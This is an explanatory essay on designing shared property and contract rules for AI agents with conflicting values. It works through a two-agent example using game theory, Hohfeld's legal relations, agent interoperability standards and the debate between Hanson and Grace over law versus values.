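# Designing a Common Rights Protocol for Agents with Different Values

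## Why agents with different values need shared rules

A common rights protocol is a set of rules about property, promises and obligations that agents can share even though they want different things. The rules set out who may do what with which things, how a promise binds the agent that makes it, and what happens after a breach. Human law is a familiar example. A buyer and a seller who disagree about religion and politics can still complete a sale, because both know what a sale is and what happens to a seller who keeps both the money and the goods. Economists, lawyers, political philosophers and computer scientists have long studied parts of such systems, mostly for people or fairly simple programs. Shared rules have become a more practical concern now that companies run AI agents for different owners and let them deal with each other directly.

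### Two agents on one site

An agent is anything that chooses among actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a program. For example, two AI agents might share a site with ten old halls, some machines and one power supply. Four halls hold records and six are empty. One agent, Archivist, wants the old records and structures left unchanged. The other, Builder, wants to turn material into new structures.

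Economists describe an agent's values with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose Archivist's function gives 4 points for each record hall left standing and 1 for each shell. Builder's gives 2 points for each hall of either kind that it dismantles, because the bricks are equally useful to it. These numbers only compare outcomes for a single agent. The sum of the two agents' scores has no meaning because there is no common unit for their points.

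Archivist and Builder can use evidence to change each other's beliefs, but neither can persuade the other to adopt its values. If Archivist shows that the timber in one hall is rotten, Builder may leave that hall alone. But if Archivist proposes that Builder adopt Archivist's utility function, Builder judges the proposal by its current function, foresees fewer new structures, and declines. Archivist rejects the reverse proposal for the same reason.

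They can still trade. Suppose each controls five halls, two with records and three without. If each uses its own, Archivist scores 11 (two record halls and three shells) and Builder scores 10. If Archivist trades its three shells for Builder's two record halls, Archivist scores 16 and Builder 12. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one agent better off and none worse off. Trading only two shells for the two record halls would also be a Pareto improvement, since Archivist would score 17 and Builder would still score 10. The agents would have to bargain over which swap to make. Both swaps require them to accept beforehand who controls which hall.

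Agents have different values, in the sense relevant here, if each can pursue its own objective even when doing so conflicts with the objectives of others. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) calls this independence. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together don't meet this test, because they have different jobs but a common goal. Traders who all want profit do, because each wants the profit for itself.

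### When keeping the peace pays

The hall swap does not settle how the agents use power and machines each day. Each day, each agent either keeps to its own share or raids the other's. The table shows each agent's gain for the day, with Archivist's listed first.

| | Builder keeps to its share | Builder raids |
|---|---|---|
| Archivist keeps to its share | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Archivist raids | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

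This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by raiding, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other raids. Mutual raiding is therefore an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, even though it would give each agent 3 instead of 1.

Repetition can make peace the better choice. In a repeated game, a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much an agent values tomorrow's gain relative to today's. Suppose each agent keeps to its share until the other raids, then raids every day afterward. Keeping the peace is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1−δ). Raiding brings 5 today and 1 on every later day, for a total of 5 + δ/(1−δ). Peace is at least as good as raiding whenever δ is 1/2 or more. At δ = 0.9, peace is worth 30 and raiding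 14. At δ = 0.3, peace is worth about 4.3 and raiding about 5.4, so the agents fight.

So two agents that care enough about the future can live in peace without sharing any values. But raiding every day forever is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so each agent needs some reason to expect the peaceful one. They must also agree on what counts as a raid. If a wall falls and Builder takes the bricks, Builder may see them as waste while Archivist sees them as part of the record. Suppose such a misunderstanding has a one in ten chance of ending the peace each day. At δ = 0.9, the value of the arrangement then falls by nearly a third, from 30 to about 20.5, even though neither agent meant to cheat.

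A shared rule with a penalty can do more than repetition, because it can make restraint the better choice even in a single meeting. If any agent that raids loses 3 points, raiding a peaceful neighbour brings 2 points and restraint brings 3. Against a raider, raiding brings −2 and restraint brings 0. Any penalty above 2 points makes restraint the better choice in both cases. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) argues more generally that property rights make theft less worthwhile than trade without making anyone less greedy. The penalty likewise leaves the two utility functions on the site unchanged. However, someone has to collect it and decide whether the bricks were waste.

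### Law or values

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson applied this kind of reasoning to future AI to dispute the view that giving such systems the right values matters most. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. Someone who must move to another country looks for a place to prosper, where local people want the newcomer's skills, goods are cheap and theft is rare. Survey answers about the residents' values hardly come into it.
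2. The same goes for choosing whom to let in. Capable, law-abiding people make good neighbours and trading partners.
3. Other people's values do affect us directly, but weakly. We may dislike those who crowd our hiking trails, and welcome those whose taste in food brings more of what we like into the local shops. Peace and productivity usually matter more.
4. AI systems resemble foreigners in these respects. If they get what they want mainly through exchanges that both sides agree to, it matters little what they want.
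5. Once AI systems far surpass humans, people will be in the position of retirees abroad, with few skills to sell and property to live on. They will need the AI systems to respect that property, and are safer if those systems keep peace among themselves by the same law.

Hanson concluded that a law acceptable to all sides matters more than agreement about values.

The third premise does not fit Archivist and Builder well. Their goals conflict over the same ten halls, so each agent's values strongly affect the other. Hanson discussed a similar case in a follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Richer neighbours may outbid you for a house with a sea view, but only if they like sea views too. If they prefer mountains, the difference in tastes leaves you better off. The harm comes from wanting the same scarce thing, which agents with similar tastes often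 do. Archivist and Builder want the same material for incompatible purposes. Even so, the trade in halls worked, because Archivist cares which halls it keeps and Builder does not.

The argument depends more on the fourth and fifth premises, and both assume that the AI systems will keep the law. On the site, that depended on Archivist's ability to retaliate. If Builder could raid every day and collect 5 each time without loss, it would do better by raiding than by holding back, whatever its discount factor. Whether the strong would still have reasons to deal with the weak is a separate dispute, in which Grace (2023) rejects the usual explanation of why humans do not trade with ants.

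Katja Grace, who studies the prospects of advanced AI, answered Hanson's original argument soon after he made it. She begins by conceding that, in principle, an agent that shares your values serves you far better than one that trades with you. This holds in the site example. Archivist gets 16 points from trade, but if Builder had Archivist's utility function, all ten halls would stand and Archivist would score 22. Builder gets 12 from trade and would get 20 if Archivist had Builder's utility function.

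As Grace pointed out, the values have to be shared in the right way. If you and I each care only about our own pleasure, we have the same values in one sense, but that gives us no reason to help each other. Two Builders would also fight over the halls if each valued only the structures it built itself.

In practice, however, Grace's position was closer to Hanson's, because simple rules are easier to check. Nobody can predict in detail what a much more intelligent agent will do, so an observer who sees it do something strange cannot tell whether it is serving the values it is supposed to have. Grace compared such agents with companies, which already do things that no single person can follow. A company asked for cheap red paint may pollute the river while making it, since the customer never mentioned clean water. Inspectors can find out, with effort, whether the company gave its workers their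 breaks, but they could hardly find out whether its policy on breaks is close to the best possible one by some agreed set of values. Similarly, Archivist can count the halls still standing on the site but cannot check whether Builder cares about records.

Grace said the case for law holds on the condition that AI improves in steps and no single agent becomes stronger than the rest of society for a long time. If one system overtook everyone at once, and only its programmer had a say in what it was like, its values would matter most. Hanson conceded in the follow-up that values make some difference, so the two disagree less than their starting points suggest. Shared values are worth more if agents can get them and confirm they have them. Where agents have different makers and cannot inspect one another, rules are what they can realistically share, and the rest of the argument depends on whether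 anyone can write good enough rules.

### What agent standards already fix

Hanson thought that strangers need rather little in common to keep the peace. They must know what behaviour to expect of each other in equilibrium and speak languages the other side can translate. Engineers have made quick progress on the language requirement, and three standards stand out in 2026.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data. Its maintainers released a new version in July 2026 and reported nearly half a billion downloads a month across the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request is now self-contained and carries the protocol version, the client's identity and its capabilities. The release also tightened the checks on who issued a credential. If Builder asks a server on the site for the floor plan of a hall, MCP specifies the request's format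 and how Builder proves that it may connect. The request format does not cover whether Archivist has a right that Builder leave the hall alone.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is the standard for agents that hand work to one another. Google launched it in 2025, the first stable version came out in March 2026, and in August it joined MCP under a common foundation. More than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), the standard defines four objects: a card that describes the agent, a task, a message, and the artifact the task produces. It treats the other agent as opaque, so a client sees the card and the state of the task but never the other agent's model, memory or plans, which is much the situation Grace had in mind.

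A2A comes closest to dealing with rights when an agent pauses a task because it lacks permission for the next step. Builder, for example, might stop to ask before taking down a hall. The request can pass up a chain of agents until it reaches someone who can decide. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents, notes that the current draft of the A2A specification leaves the scope, validity and revocation of the permission to others. The released version likewise treats the limits of authority as "not prescribed by the protocol". So if Archivist agrees and then withdraws its consent partway through the demolition, A2A has no rule for the case. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly concludes that the participants need additional arrangements before one agent has meaningful legal authority to act towards another.

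Payments have their own standard, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google has donated to an industry association for open standards (Google, *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Under its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a shopping agent carries two signed mandates. One proves to the merchant that the agent may buy these particular goods, and the other proves to the payment companies that it may pay for them. A user can also sign limits in advance and let the agent shop alone. If Builder orders steel, the mandates and receipts give good evidence of what its owner authorised. They do not establish whether the supplier had a right to sell the steel, and the specification excludes dispute resolution and the passing of mandates from one shopping agent to another.

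*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) checked five standards, including MCP and A2A, for six things a self-governing group of agents would need, such as membership rules, voting and a record of dissent. With two points for full support and one for partial support, MCP and A2A each scored 1 out of 12. None of the five standards provided for voting. The comparison used the November 2025 version of MCP. It excluded resource allocation, which it treated as a product of governance, so it did not test for ownership rules. Kang and Diponegoro also noted that A2A allows extensions that could add governance rules, but that nobody had yet used them to do so.

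A rights protocol could send its rules as messages within these standards rather than replace them. Some proposals already assume that such rules exist. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent that suffers a loss from a subcontractor's failure claims against the agent it hired, which then claims against the subcontractor. This works only if all three agree on what a contract is and when someone has broken it.

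### What a rights protocol has to answer

A party is an agent that can hold rights and owe duties under the protocol. A protocol has to answer at least these questions before Archivist and Builder can rely on it.

- What can a party own? Archivist may hold a hall and still not know whether the fallen bricks, or the power that runs to the hall, come with it.
- How do the parties come to recognise the same boundaries? Builder's survey may divide the site by walls and Archivist's catalogue by collections, and one collection may fill parts of three halls.
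- How does a promise bind? Builder agrees to wait until Archivist has scanned a hall, and a year later the scan is still running.
- What follows a breach, and who decides that there was one?
- On what terms do the parties settle, when both two shells and three would be an acceptable price for the record halls?
- Who makes the rules, and who may change them once one party has come to depend on them?
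- Who is a party? The site may also contain a second copy of Builder, a repair robot with no goals of its own, and a human owner who has not visited for years.

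## What a property right has to specify

Suppose the protocol records that Archivist owns a server in one of its halls. The practical effect is on other agents, although this looks like a fact about only Archivist and the server. *Some Reflections on Ownership in English Law* (1941) illustrates this with a ring that a customer buys and leaves in the jeweller's window. The ring is unchanged, but the jeweller must now leave it alone unless the customer agrees, a duty the customer owed the jeweller before the sale. A useful record of Archivist's ownership therefore has to specify what everyone else must, may and can do about the server.

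### Hohfeld's eight relations

*Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, by the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1913), supplied the vocabulary. Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things, and separated them into eight relations that form four pairs. Whenever one party holds one side of a pair, another holds the other. For the server, the pairs are as follows.

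- Claim and duty. Archivist has a claim that Builder not use the server. This is the same thing as Builder's duty to Archivist not to use it. Archivist has a separate claim against every other party.
- Liberty and no-claim. Archivist may use the server, because it has no duty to leave it idle. Builder has no claim that Archivist leave it idle. (Hohfeld's own terms were "privilege" and "no-right".)
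- Power and liability. Archivist can change these relations by lending, selling or abandoning the server. Builder has a liability, which here means only that Archivist's act can change Builder's position, perhaps for the better.
- Immunity and disability. Builder cannot sell the server or excuse anyone else from the duty to leave it alone. Builder's disability is Archivist's immunity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) analyzes ownership of a computer in much the same way. Claims and liberties concern the computer itself, while powers and immunities concern those claims and liberties. None of these gives Archivist a say over Builder's property, however much Archivist cares about it, which later causes a problem for collective choice.

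Hohfeld also arranged the relations as opposites, but these don't all have the same logical form. A liberty is the absence of a duty with the opposite content. If D(φ) is a duty to do φ, the liberty to do φ is not-D(not-φ). Archivist may run the server because it has no duty to keep it off, and it could consistently also have a contractual duty to run it. A no-claim is the absence of a claim with the same content, not-C(φ). *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025), which translates Hohfeld's relations into formal logic, points out this asymmetry. A program that defined a liberty as not-D(φ), by analogy with a no-claim, would conclude that an agent with a duty to run the server was not at liberty to run it.

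Hohfeld used the example of a shrimp salad to show that liberties can exist without claims. The owners tell a guest that he may eat the salad if he can, but they don't agree to stay out of his way. Neither the guest who eats the salad nor an owner who holds on to the dish wrongs anyone. Archivist might let Builder use the server's spare memory on the same terms. If Archivist later fills the memory itself, Builder loses something useful but has no grounds for complaint. Builder would have grounds if it had a claim to the memory, but a log entry that reads "access granted" doesn't show whether it has a claim or only a liberty.

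Powers also differ from liberties and from practical abilities. A landowner who has promised one neighbour not to sell to another still has the power to do so, and the sale would be valid even though it broke the promise. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) shows how a power can outlast the matching ability, or the reverse. In its example, an owner leaves goods with a broker to sell. If the broker becomes insolvent, its authority ends, but it still has the goods and can sell them. If it sells them while solvent, its power to sell remains after the goods are gone. Marino and colleagues prove that these faults need different repairs if a repair may only remove powers or abilities. A change in the rules can cancel the leftover power, but only a change in the physical or software setup can remove the broker's ability. So if Builder's password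 still works after Archivist withdraws consent, the register can make the next login a breach but cannot prevent it.

### The fields of an entry

An entry in a shared register has to turn these relations into particulars. It needs at least nine fields.

| Field | What it settles | Possible entry for the server |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Which party has the claims and powers | Archivist |
| Object | Which thing they concern | The machine with a given serial number, but not the files on it |
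| Boundary | What counts as a crossing | Opening the case, or logging in without Archivist's key |
| Permitted uses | What the holder and others may do | Archivist: anything that does not overload the shared power supply. Others: reading the public catalogue |
| Consent | Which signal lifts another party's duty | A message signed by Archivist that names the use and an end time |
| Duration | When the right and each consent end | Ownership: no fixed end. Consent: at the end time, or earlier if Archivist withdraws it |
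| Transfer | Who may sell, lend or abandon it | Archivist may do all three. A borrower may not lend it on |
| Defences | When a crossing is not a breach | Consent, rescue from fire, or an order under the protocol |
| Remedy | What follows a breach | Return and repair, plus a penalty for deliberate taking |

Several of these fields come from the legal scholar A. M. Honoré's list of eleven standard features of ownership, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* sets out. Besides use and sale, the list includes the right to consume or destroy the thing, the absence of a fixed date when ownership ends, and the possible loss of the thing to creditors. Some theorists think that ownership is only a bundle of such features, which the law can combine in any way. Others reply that for ordinary movable things, such as umbrellas and cars, ownership includes all of these features in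 nearly every legal system.

A protocol could make the whole package the default and record only departures from it. Archivist and Builder would want some departures, especially over the right to destroy a hall. If the features can be separated, Archivist could rent Builder a record hall as a workshop and keep the right to decide whether it is destroyed.

The register has to describe consent in as much detail as ownership. In *Rights and commitment in multi-agent agreements*, Norman, Sierra and Jennings record which agent granted each right. They distinguish a right that an agent can use once, such as an option to buy, from one that lasts until someone revokes it, such as a vote. They also consider whether the holder may pass the right on. A trader can sell an option, for example, but a member of parliament cannot transfer the right to question ministers. If the register included these details,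 Archivist could withdraw its consent halfway through a demolition, the case for which A2A has no rule. Builder would have to stop, but might keep a liberty to prop up whatever it had loosened.

### Szabo's law for robots

In 2006 Nick Szabo, who had earlier proposed the self-executing "smart contract", sketched a law for robots that fills in several of these fields. He based it on the English common law of trespass. He rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because they govern servants rather than equals and require a robot to recognise and predict harm to humans, which he thought far too subjective to compute. Szabo's robots own property and respond to incentives such as fines and the threat of damage. Programmers would enter them in contests to test legal rules without hurting anyone.

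In this system a breach is the crossing of a surface, and each kind of breach has its own sensors.

- Battery is touching another robot's body. A touch sensor detects it.
- Trespass to land is entering a space that another robot owns. Laser beams around the space detect it.
- Taking or interfering with movable goods needs touch sensors and probably radio tags or satellite positioning. Szabo left the details open.
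- Assault is a credible threat of imminent battery. Detecting it takes radar, sonar or video that can recognise threatening movements, and Szabo left this open too.

A robot trespasses if it forces its way across a marked boundary, with no separate test of intent or harm. The crossing serves as proof of intent, since a robot that forces its way across very probably meant to. The robot has three possible defences: consent, self-defence and legal authorisation. The owner can give consent in a standard message, or circumstances can imply it, as when robots bump into each other in a crowd. Punishment relies on legal authorisation, since it also crosses boundaries and would otherwise be a trespass.

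These rules would protect the server well against a plain theft, but they still depend partly on intent. Szabo excluded touches that were probably accidental, and judging that a robot's path was no accident is close to judging what the robot was trying to do.

One reader of the proposal objected that law works with hindsight. A court selects the facts that matter after the event and builds an account of cause and fault from them. The reader thought Szabo was using a way of describing past events to prescribe future ones. Suppose Builder breaks a laser beam at night and carries the server out of the hall. Builder may be stealing the server, rescuing it from a fire, or rescuing it from a fire that Builder started by careless welding. The sensor records the same crossing in each case. A defence for rescue would excuse Builder even in the welding case unless the drafter had anticipated it, and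 a drafter can't anticipate every case.

Szabo doubted that anyone could automate law completely without some injustice. In human disputes, he expected sensors mostly to give notice and gather evidence, which in clear cases might shift the burden of proof to the party that crossed. A protocol could work similarly. The sensor would establish that Builder crossed, Builder would have to offer a defence, and someone would judge it afterwards.

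A designer might prefer to make breaches impossible. *Social Computing and Decentralized AI* (Singh, 2025), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a mechanic who needs an insurer's approval for any part that costs more than $500. Software could block the order until the insurer approves it, just as a lock without exceptions would keep Builder out of the burning hall. Alternatively, a rule could require approval but leave the mechanic able to order an urgent part and answer for it later.

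### Three ways to protect a right

The remedy depends on a further choice among three rules, which Calabresi and Melamed (1972) set out in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. Under a property rule, others can get the thing only by buying it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, they may take or destroy it if they pay a price that an outside body sets. If the thing is inalienable, the holder may not sell it.

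Archivist's points and Builder's points have no common unit, but both agents use power, so each can value the server in hours of power. That value shows only how the agent ranks the server against power. If Archivist would give up the server for 40 hours and Builder would offer up to 60, a property rule lets them trade at a figure in between, and both gain. If Archivist's minimum were 80, Builder would look for another machine. Nobody else needs to know these figures, so a property rule suits a few agents who can talk beforehand.

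A property rule works less well when a buyer needs the agreement of many holders. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract of land that belongs to 1,000 owners, each of whom values a parcel at $8,000. A town would pay $10 million to make it a park, so each owner has a reason to hold out for a share of the $2 million gain. If 300 owners demand $16,000 and the rest accept $8,000, the total is $10.4 million, which is more than the town would pay, and the park isn't built. A liability rule lets the town take the land at an assessed price. Fast messages between AI agents would shorten the bargaining but would not remove the reason to hold out. Liability rules also suit accidents, because a driver cannot negotiate beforehand with everyone who might be hurt.

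The assessed price is the weak point. Suppose a panel values the server at 50 hours, and Builder takes it at that price and ends up 10 hours better off. Archivist also gains 10 hours if its true minimum was 40, but loses 30 if its minimum was 80. The panel cannot find out which by asking, because Archivist has reason to answer 80 in both cases.

An owner may have no true minimum, because no amount of compensation would make up for the loss. Suppose the server holds the only scans of a lost record, which are worth 4 points to Archivist, and h hours of power are worth 3h/(h + 10) points to it. Ten hours are worth 1.5 points and 90 hours are worth 2.7, but no number of hours is worth as much as 3. Builder will take the scans if the panel sets compensation anywhere below 60 hours, and Archivist will be worse off whatever the figure. Under a property rule, Archivist can refuse.

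Making a right inalienable can make sense when selling it would hurt outsiders. Suppose Archivist's minimum is back at 40 hours, and the server carries a catalogue for 100 outside readers, each of whom would give one hour to keep it. A sale gains Archivist and Builder 20 hours between them, but the readers lose 100. The readers could offer Archivist hours not to sell, but each has a reason to let the others contribute. Banning the sale therefore saves a net 80 hours, though with five readers it would waste 15. Calabresi and Melamed also mention harms that nobody can value acceptably, and people who restrict their own choices to guard against temptation. Archivist might want such a ban to protect itself if Builder were a very persuasive negotiator.

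None of these prices measures need, because an agent with plenty of power can offer more hours for the same benefit. Calabresi and Melamed acknowledge that the efficient outcome depends on what each party starts with.

They also explain why a thief should pay more than the value of the goods. If thieves owed only the assessed value, anyone could turn a property rule into a liability rule by stealing. Unlike a careless driver, a thief could have asked the owner first. This supports having the server penalize deliberate taking but require only compensation for accidents.

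### Four hard cases

Property rights in data are difficult to specify because copying leaves the original in place. If Builder copies the scans, Archivist has lost nothing under an entry that covers only the machine. Szabo's sensors might detect an unauthorised login, but they would not detect Builder later giving the copy to a third agent, because that crosses none of Archivist's boundaries. The entry therefore has to cover acts such as copying, forwarding and altering the data.

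Singh's slides include rules of this kind for health data from wearable devices. A user may allow a company to disclose certain data to a third party, and may later revoke that permission. Once the third party has read the data, it must not forward it. After more than two breaches within a year of the user's signing up, the company owes it to the user to sanction the offender. In Hohfeld's framework, which *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) also uses, the user has a power over disclosure as well as claims. Such rules bind only the parties to the protocol, and nobody can easily confirm that Builder has deleted its last copy. But Archivist may not need secrecy. If it only wants the records to survive unaltered, extra copies help, and the entry can allow copying while forbidding changes to the original.

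Pollution can cross a boundary without anyone entering. Dust from Builder's demolition might drift into a record hall, for example, and a rule against every crossing would make each speck a trespass and stop all building. The boundary field therefore needs a threshold for how much may cross, as well as the boundary's location. For dust above the threshold, Calabresi and Melamed's scheme gives four possible rules. In the table, Archivist loses 30 hours of power to dust damage, and Builder can prevent the damage by spraying water, which uses 20 hours of power.

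| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Archivist may forbid the dust | Builder sprays, at a cost of 20 |
| Builder may make dust but must pay for the damage | Builder sprays for 20 rather than pay 30 |
| Builder may make dust freely | Archivist pays Builder between 20 and 30 to spray |
| Archivist may stop the dust if it compensates Builder | Archivist pays 20 and Builder sprays |

Builder sprays in every case, and only who pays changes. This assumes that the agents can bargain easily and that any assessed figure is accurate. If they have no time to bargain and a panel puts the damage at 15 hours, a Builder that must pay for damage will pay the 15 and carry on, leaving Archivist 15 hours short. Where dust would ruin records that no payment can replace, Archivist needs a way to stop it. The rule in the last row provides one, and it requires an estimate only of Builder's loss, which is much easier to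 measure than the harm to Archivist.

The protocol has to specify which act makes an unclaimed resource an agent's property. Suppose a storm uncovers a seam of clay that appears in nobody's entry in the register. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a shell on a beach, which anyone may pick up because nobody has a duty to leave it. Both agents have the same liberty to dig the clay, and neither has a claim that the other stay away. If sending a message to the register is enough to acquire the clay, the faster agent could claim everything on the site within seconds. If an agent has to dig, Archivist can never qualify, because it wants the ground undisturbed.

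Prewitt and Henderson (2024), in *PCO*, propose replacing permanent grants with "partial common ownership", in which users bid for a licence that runs for a limited time and then returns to auction. The outgoing holder receives the winning bid, and a community with a stake in the resource, such as the people who live near it, receives a percentage as a fee. This would suit Builder, which could use the clay and move on. Archivist would have to outbid Builder at every auction, and if it lost even once, Builder could destroy what Archivist wanted to keep.

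The last difficulty is that two agents may describe one object differently. Prewitt and Henderson point out that a café mug is also a lump of clay and part of a set of tableware. Builder's survey might list the bricks from a fallen wall as "two tonnes of brick", while Archivist's catalogue might list them as "north wall".

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that work for different people or organisations. Each agent announces what it plans to change before it acts, and a coordinator reports any overlap. If nobody settles the conflict in time, the coordinator blocks further changes to the disputed part. In one trial, one agent planned to fix a security bug in a web application while another planned to remove duplicated code. The coordinator found two files in both plans, and the agents agreed that the security fix should go first.

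The overlap was easy to find because both agents used the same file names. Comparing the two entries for the bricks would not reveal an overlap, and MPAC leaves the method of detection to whoever builds the coordinator. Blocking changes during a dispute also favours Archivist, which wants the bricks to stay where they are. A better entry would identify the bricks by their position and divide the rights in them. Archivist could have a claim that nobody move them until it has recorded how they fell, and Builder could have a liberty to take them afterwards. For this to work, both agents must know which bricks the entry covers, and each must know that the other knows.

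## How agents could recognise the same boundaries

A register entry protects Archivist only if Builder acts on it, and Archivist can plan around the entry only if it expects Builder to do so. Agents that share neither values nor a judge need another basis for that expectation. The philosopher David Hume offered one in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He argued that people leave each other's goods alone because each sees an advantage in doing so as long as the others do the same. They don't have to promise anything first, just as two men rowing a boat can keep the same stroke without having given each other their word. A pattern like this, which each agent follows because it expects the others to follow it, is called a convention.

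### Possessors fight and newcomers yield

Hume's account is incomplete without an explanation of why nobody gains by cheating. The biologist John Maynard Smith helped provide one with the hawk–dove game, a model of how animals contest territory. The economist Robert Sugden later applied it to human property, as Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020) recount in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*.

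Suppose pairs of agents from a large population keep meeting over generators, each worth 4 points to whichever agent gets it. An agent that plays hawk fights until it wins or is hurt. An agent that plays dove leaves if the other fights and shares if the other doesn't. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to gain 4 points or be hurt and lose 10, so each can expect (4 − 10)/2 = −3. The table shows what an agent gets for each choice.

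| | The other plays hawk | The other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| It plays hawk | −3 | 4 |
| It plays dove | 0 | 2 |

Fighting is the better choice against a dove but not against a hawk, whereas raiding was always the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Neither an all-dove nor an all-hawk population would therefore be stable. If a share p of the population plays hawk, a hawk averages −3p + 4(1 − p) and a dove averages 2(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 0.4, which is the value of the prize divided by the loss from an injury. Everyone then averages 1.2, and 16% of meetings end in a fight.

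If the agents can tell which of them reached the generator first, they can use Maynard Smith's "bourgeois" strategy, which is to fight as the possessor and yield as the newcomer. If every agent follows it and is the possessor in half of its meetings, each averages a payoff of 2 and nobody gets hurt. The next table shows how a single agent would do in this population if it behaved differently.

| What the single agent does | As possessor | As newcomer | Average |
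|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the convention | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always plays hawk | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Always plays dove | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Yields as possessor, fights as newcomer | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |

No agent gains by deviating, so the convention needs no judge. But the payoffs equally support the reverse convention, in which newcomers fight and possessors yield. If everyone else followed that convention, a single agent that defended its generator would average −0.5.

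Animals nevertheless almost always favour the possessor. Fabbri and colleagues cite a survey of 100 papers in which 84 species followed the bourgeois convention and one followed the reverse. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* points out that the simple game cannot explain this without some further difference between owners and intruders. Biologists have suggested that possession may help in a fight, or that a territory may be worth more to an animal that already knows it. Under the reverse convention, nobody would keep anything long enough to benefit from it. This last reason would matter more to Archivist than to Builder, because Builder could seize a hall and dismantle it before the next newcomer arrived, while Archivist needs its halls to stand indefinitely.

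The convention also requires the agents to agree on who the possessor is. Male speckled wood butterflies hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor. In an early experiment, a researcher netted the male in a patch and released it once another had moved in, and the new occupant won every contest. But *Game theory in biology* reports that in later field observations, males that left for a while and came back usually recaptured their patches. If Archivist's robots leave a hall for a week and Builder moves in, Archivist may count itself the possessor because it was there before, and Builder because it is there now. Both then fight, and each can expect −3.

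This also assumes that the agents are equally strong. Suppose Builder gains an extra f points whenever it fights a weaker agent. As a newcomer facing a possessor that will fight, it gets −3 + f by fighting and 0 by yielding, so it does better by following the convention only if f is below 3. *Avoiding the bullies* models populations with this kind of inequality. When agents met at random, the convention survived a good deal of inequality but broke down when the inequality became too great. When agents could choose whom to deal with, they isolated the bullies, and the convention survived at any level of inequality. Archivist can't choose whom to deal with if Builder is the only other agent on the site.

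### What strangers would expect of each other

Agents that have never met cannot use shared history to work out which convention applies. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people can often coordinate without communicating by choosing a focal point, the option they expect each other to choose. For example, two people who must meet in Paris tomorrow, and who know they cannot contact each other, will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon.

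The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2026) applies this to morality in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*. He imagines asking beings from a vast range of civilisations whether stealing is good or bad. They cannot confer, each tries to give the most common answer, and all know this. Critch argues they would answer "bad". His claim is about what they would say in this game, and "bad" means only that stealing counts against a plan, other things being equal.

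He defines stealing without mentioning money, law or human bodies. In his definition, stealing means crossing the resource boundary of an agent that can coordinate with others, without that agent's permission and in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. This excludes predation and parasitism where they are a stable part of what everyone expects.

The argument depends on a norm against stealing being easy to justify and the opposite norm being hard even to imagine in practice. Anything that makes plans needs some of its resources to stay where it expects them. If a civilisation openly held that stealing is good, each part of it would have to devote much of its effort to guarding its supplies from every other part. The exceptions are contrived, such as a society with no local plans at all. A respondent who notices that the case against stealing is short and the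 case for it is strained will expect others to notice too, and so will lean towards "bad" and expect them to do the same. Critch adds that the norm also works between groups, and between groups of groups, so civilisations that hold it can grow larger and make up more of the population answering the question.

He accepts that a simple argument can mislead. Suppose 10% of beings answer "good" and 20% answer "bad", both for simple reasons, while 70% answer "good" for a reason too hard for humans to follow. A human might then guess "bad" and be wrong.

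Critch also separates recognising a norm from endorsing it and from following it. He grew up near communities where anyone asked to match the majority's answer would have said that sex before marriage was bad, although most people there were having it. Builder could know that strangers would condemn theft, say that it condemns theft too, and still take the bricks. Critch gives a practical reason for following the norm. An agent that visibly keeps to simple, widely recognised rules has more potential partners and uses fewer resources on conflict. This gives Builder a reason to follow the norm only to the extent that it needs partners.

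One reader objected that many groups forbid theft among themselves and approve of it against outsiders. Critch had already argued that such a group accepts the norm within the circle where it coordinates, and could still work out what the wider population would answer. The reader replied that the group would find the question badly posed, and that if it were split in two, the natural answers would be that stealing from insiders is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Critch answered that theft between groups is ordinary theft at a higher level, where the groups are themselves members of a larger system that can gain from trade or collapse in conflict. He conceded that stealing from outsiders might still count as the lesser wrong, and that in some human groups the reader's pair of answers would be the focal one. Critch's reply works best where a larger system exists, and Archivist and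 Builder belong to one only if the protocol creates it.

A more radical criticism was that the idea of stealing reflects human circumstances. Programmers routinely shut down their coding agents and reclaim the resources, and nobody calls this theft. A civilisation of many agents that all served one central intelligence might find asking permission a waste of time, or never think about stealing at all. On this view, theft matters to humans because they cannot give each other the same values, and because a conqueror cannot create loyal agents to make full use of what it seizes.

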